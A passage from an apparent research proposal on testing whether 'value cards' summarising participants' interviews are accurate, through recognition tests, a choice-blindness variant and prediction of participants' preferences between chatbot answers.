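For the third check, each participant would see her own card mixed with five cards from other people who had discussed the same prompt. A guess would be right one time in six, so about 20 of 120 participants would succeed by luck, and more than 30 successes would be hard to explain that way. The researchers should wait a few weeks and reword all the cards, so that people can't just recognise a phrase. They should also leave out other people's cards that express the same value, since choosing one of those would hardly be wrong. A tougher version would use the Lund group's method of giving some people a stranger's card as if it were their own and counting how many object.

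Prediction is the most useful of the four for a developer. Participants would choose between two chatbot answers to each new prompt, and a model would try to predict their choices from one of these sources: the participant's age, sex and politics; another person's card; the participant's own card; or the participant's whole interview. If a participant's own card predicted no better than a stranger's, it would contain nothing specific to her that bears on these choices. If the whole interview predicted much better than the card, the card would have left out something important. Because people sometimes choose against their values, the researchers should also ask participants which answer, after thinking it over, they would want the chatbot to give.

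A suitable prompt for the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card would be a Muslim user's request for help keeping up his daily prayers. We would expect her to want ChatGPT to encourage him if we went by her card, but not if we went by her interview.
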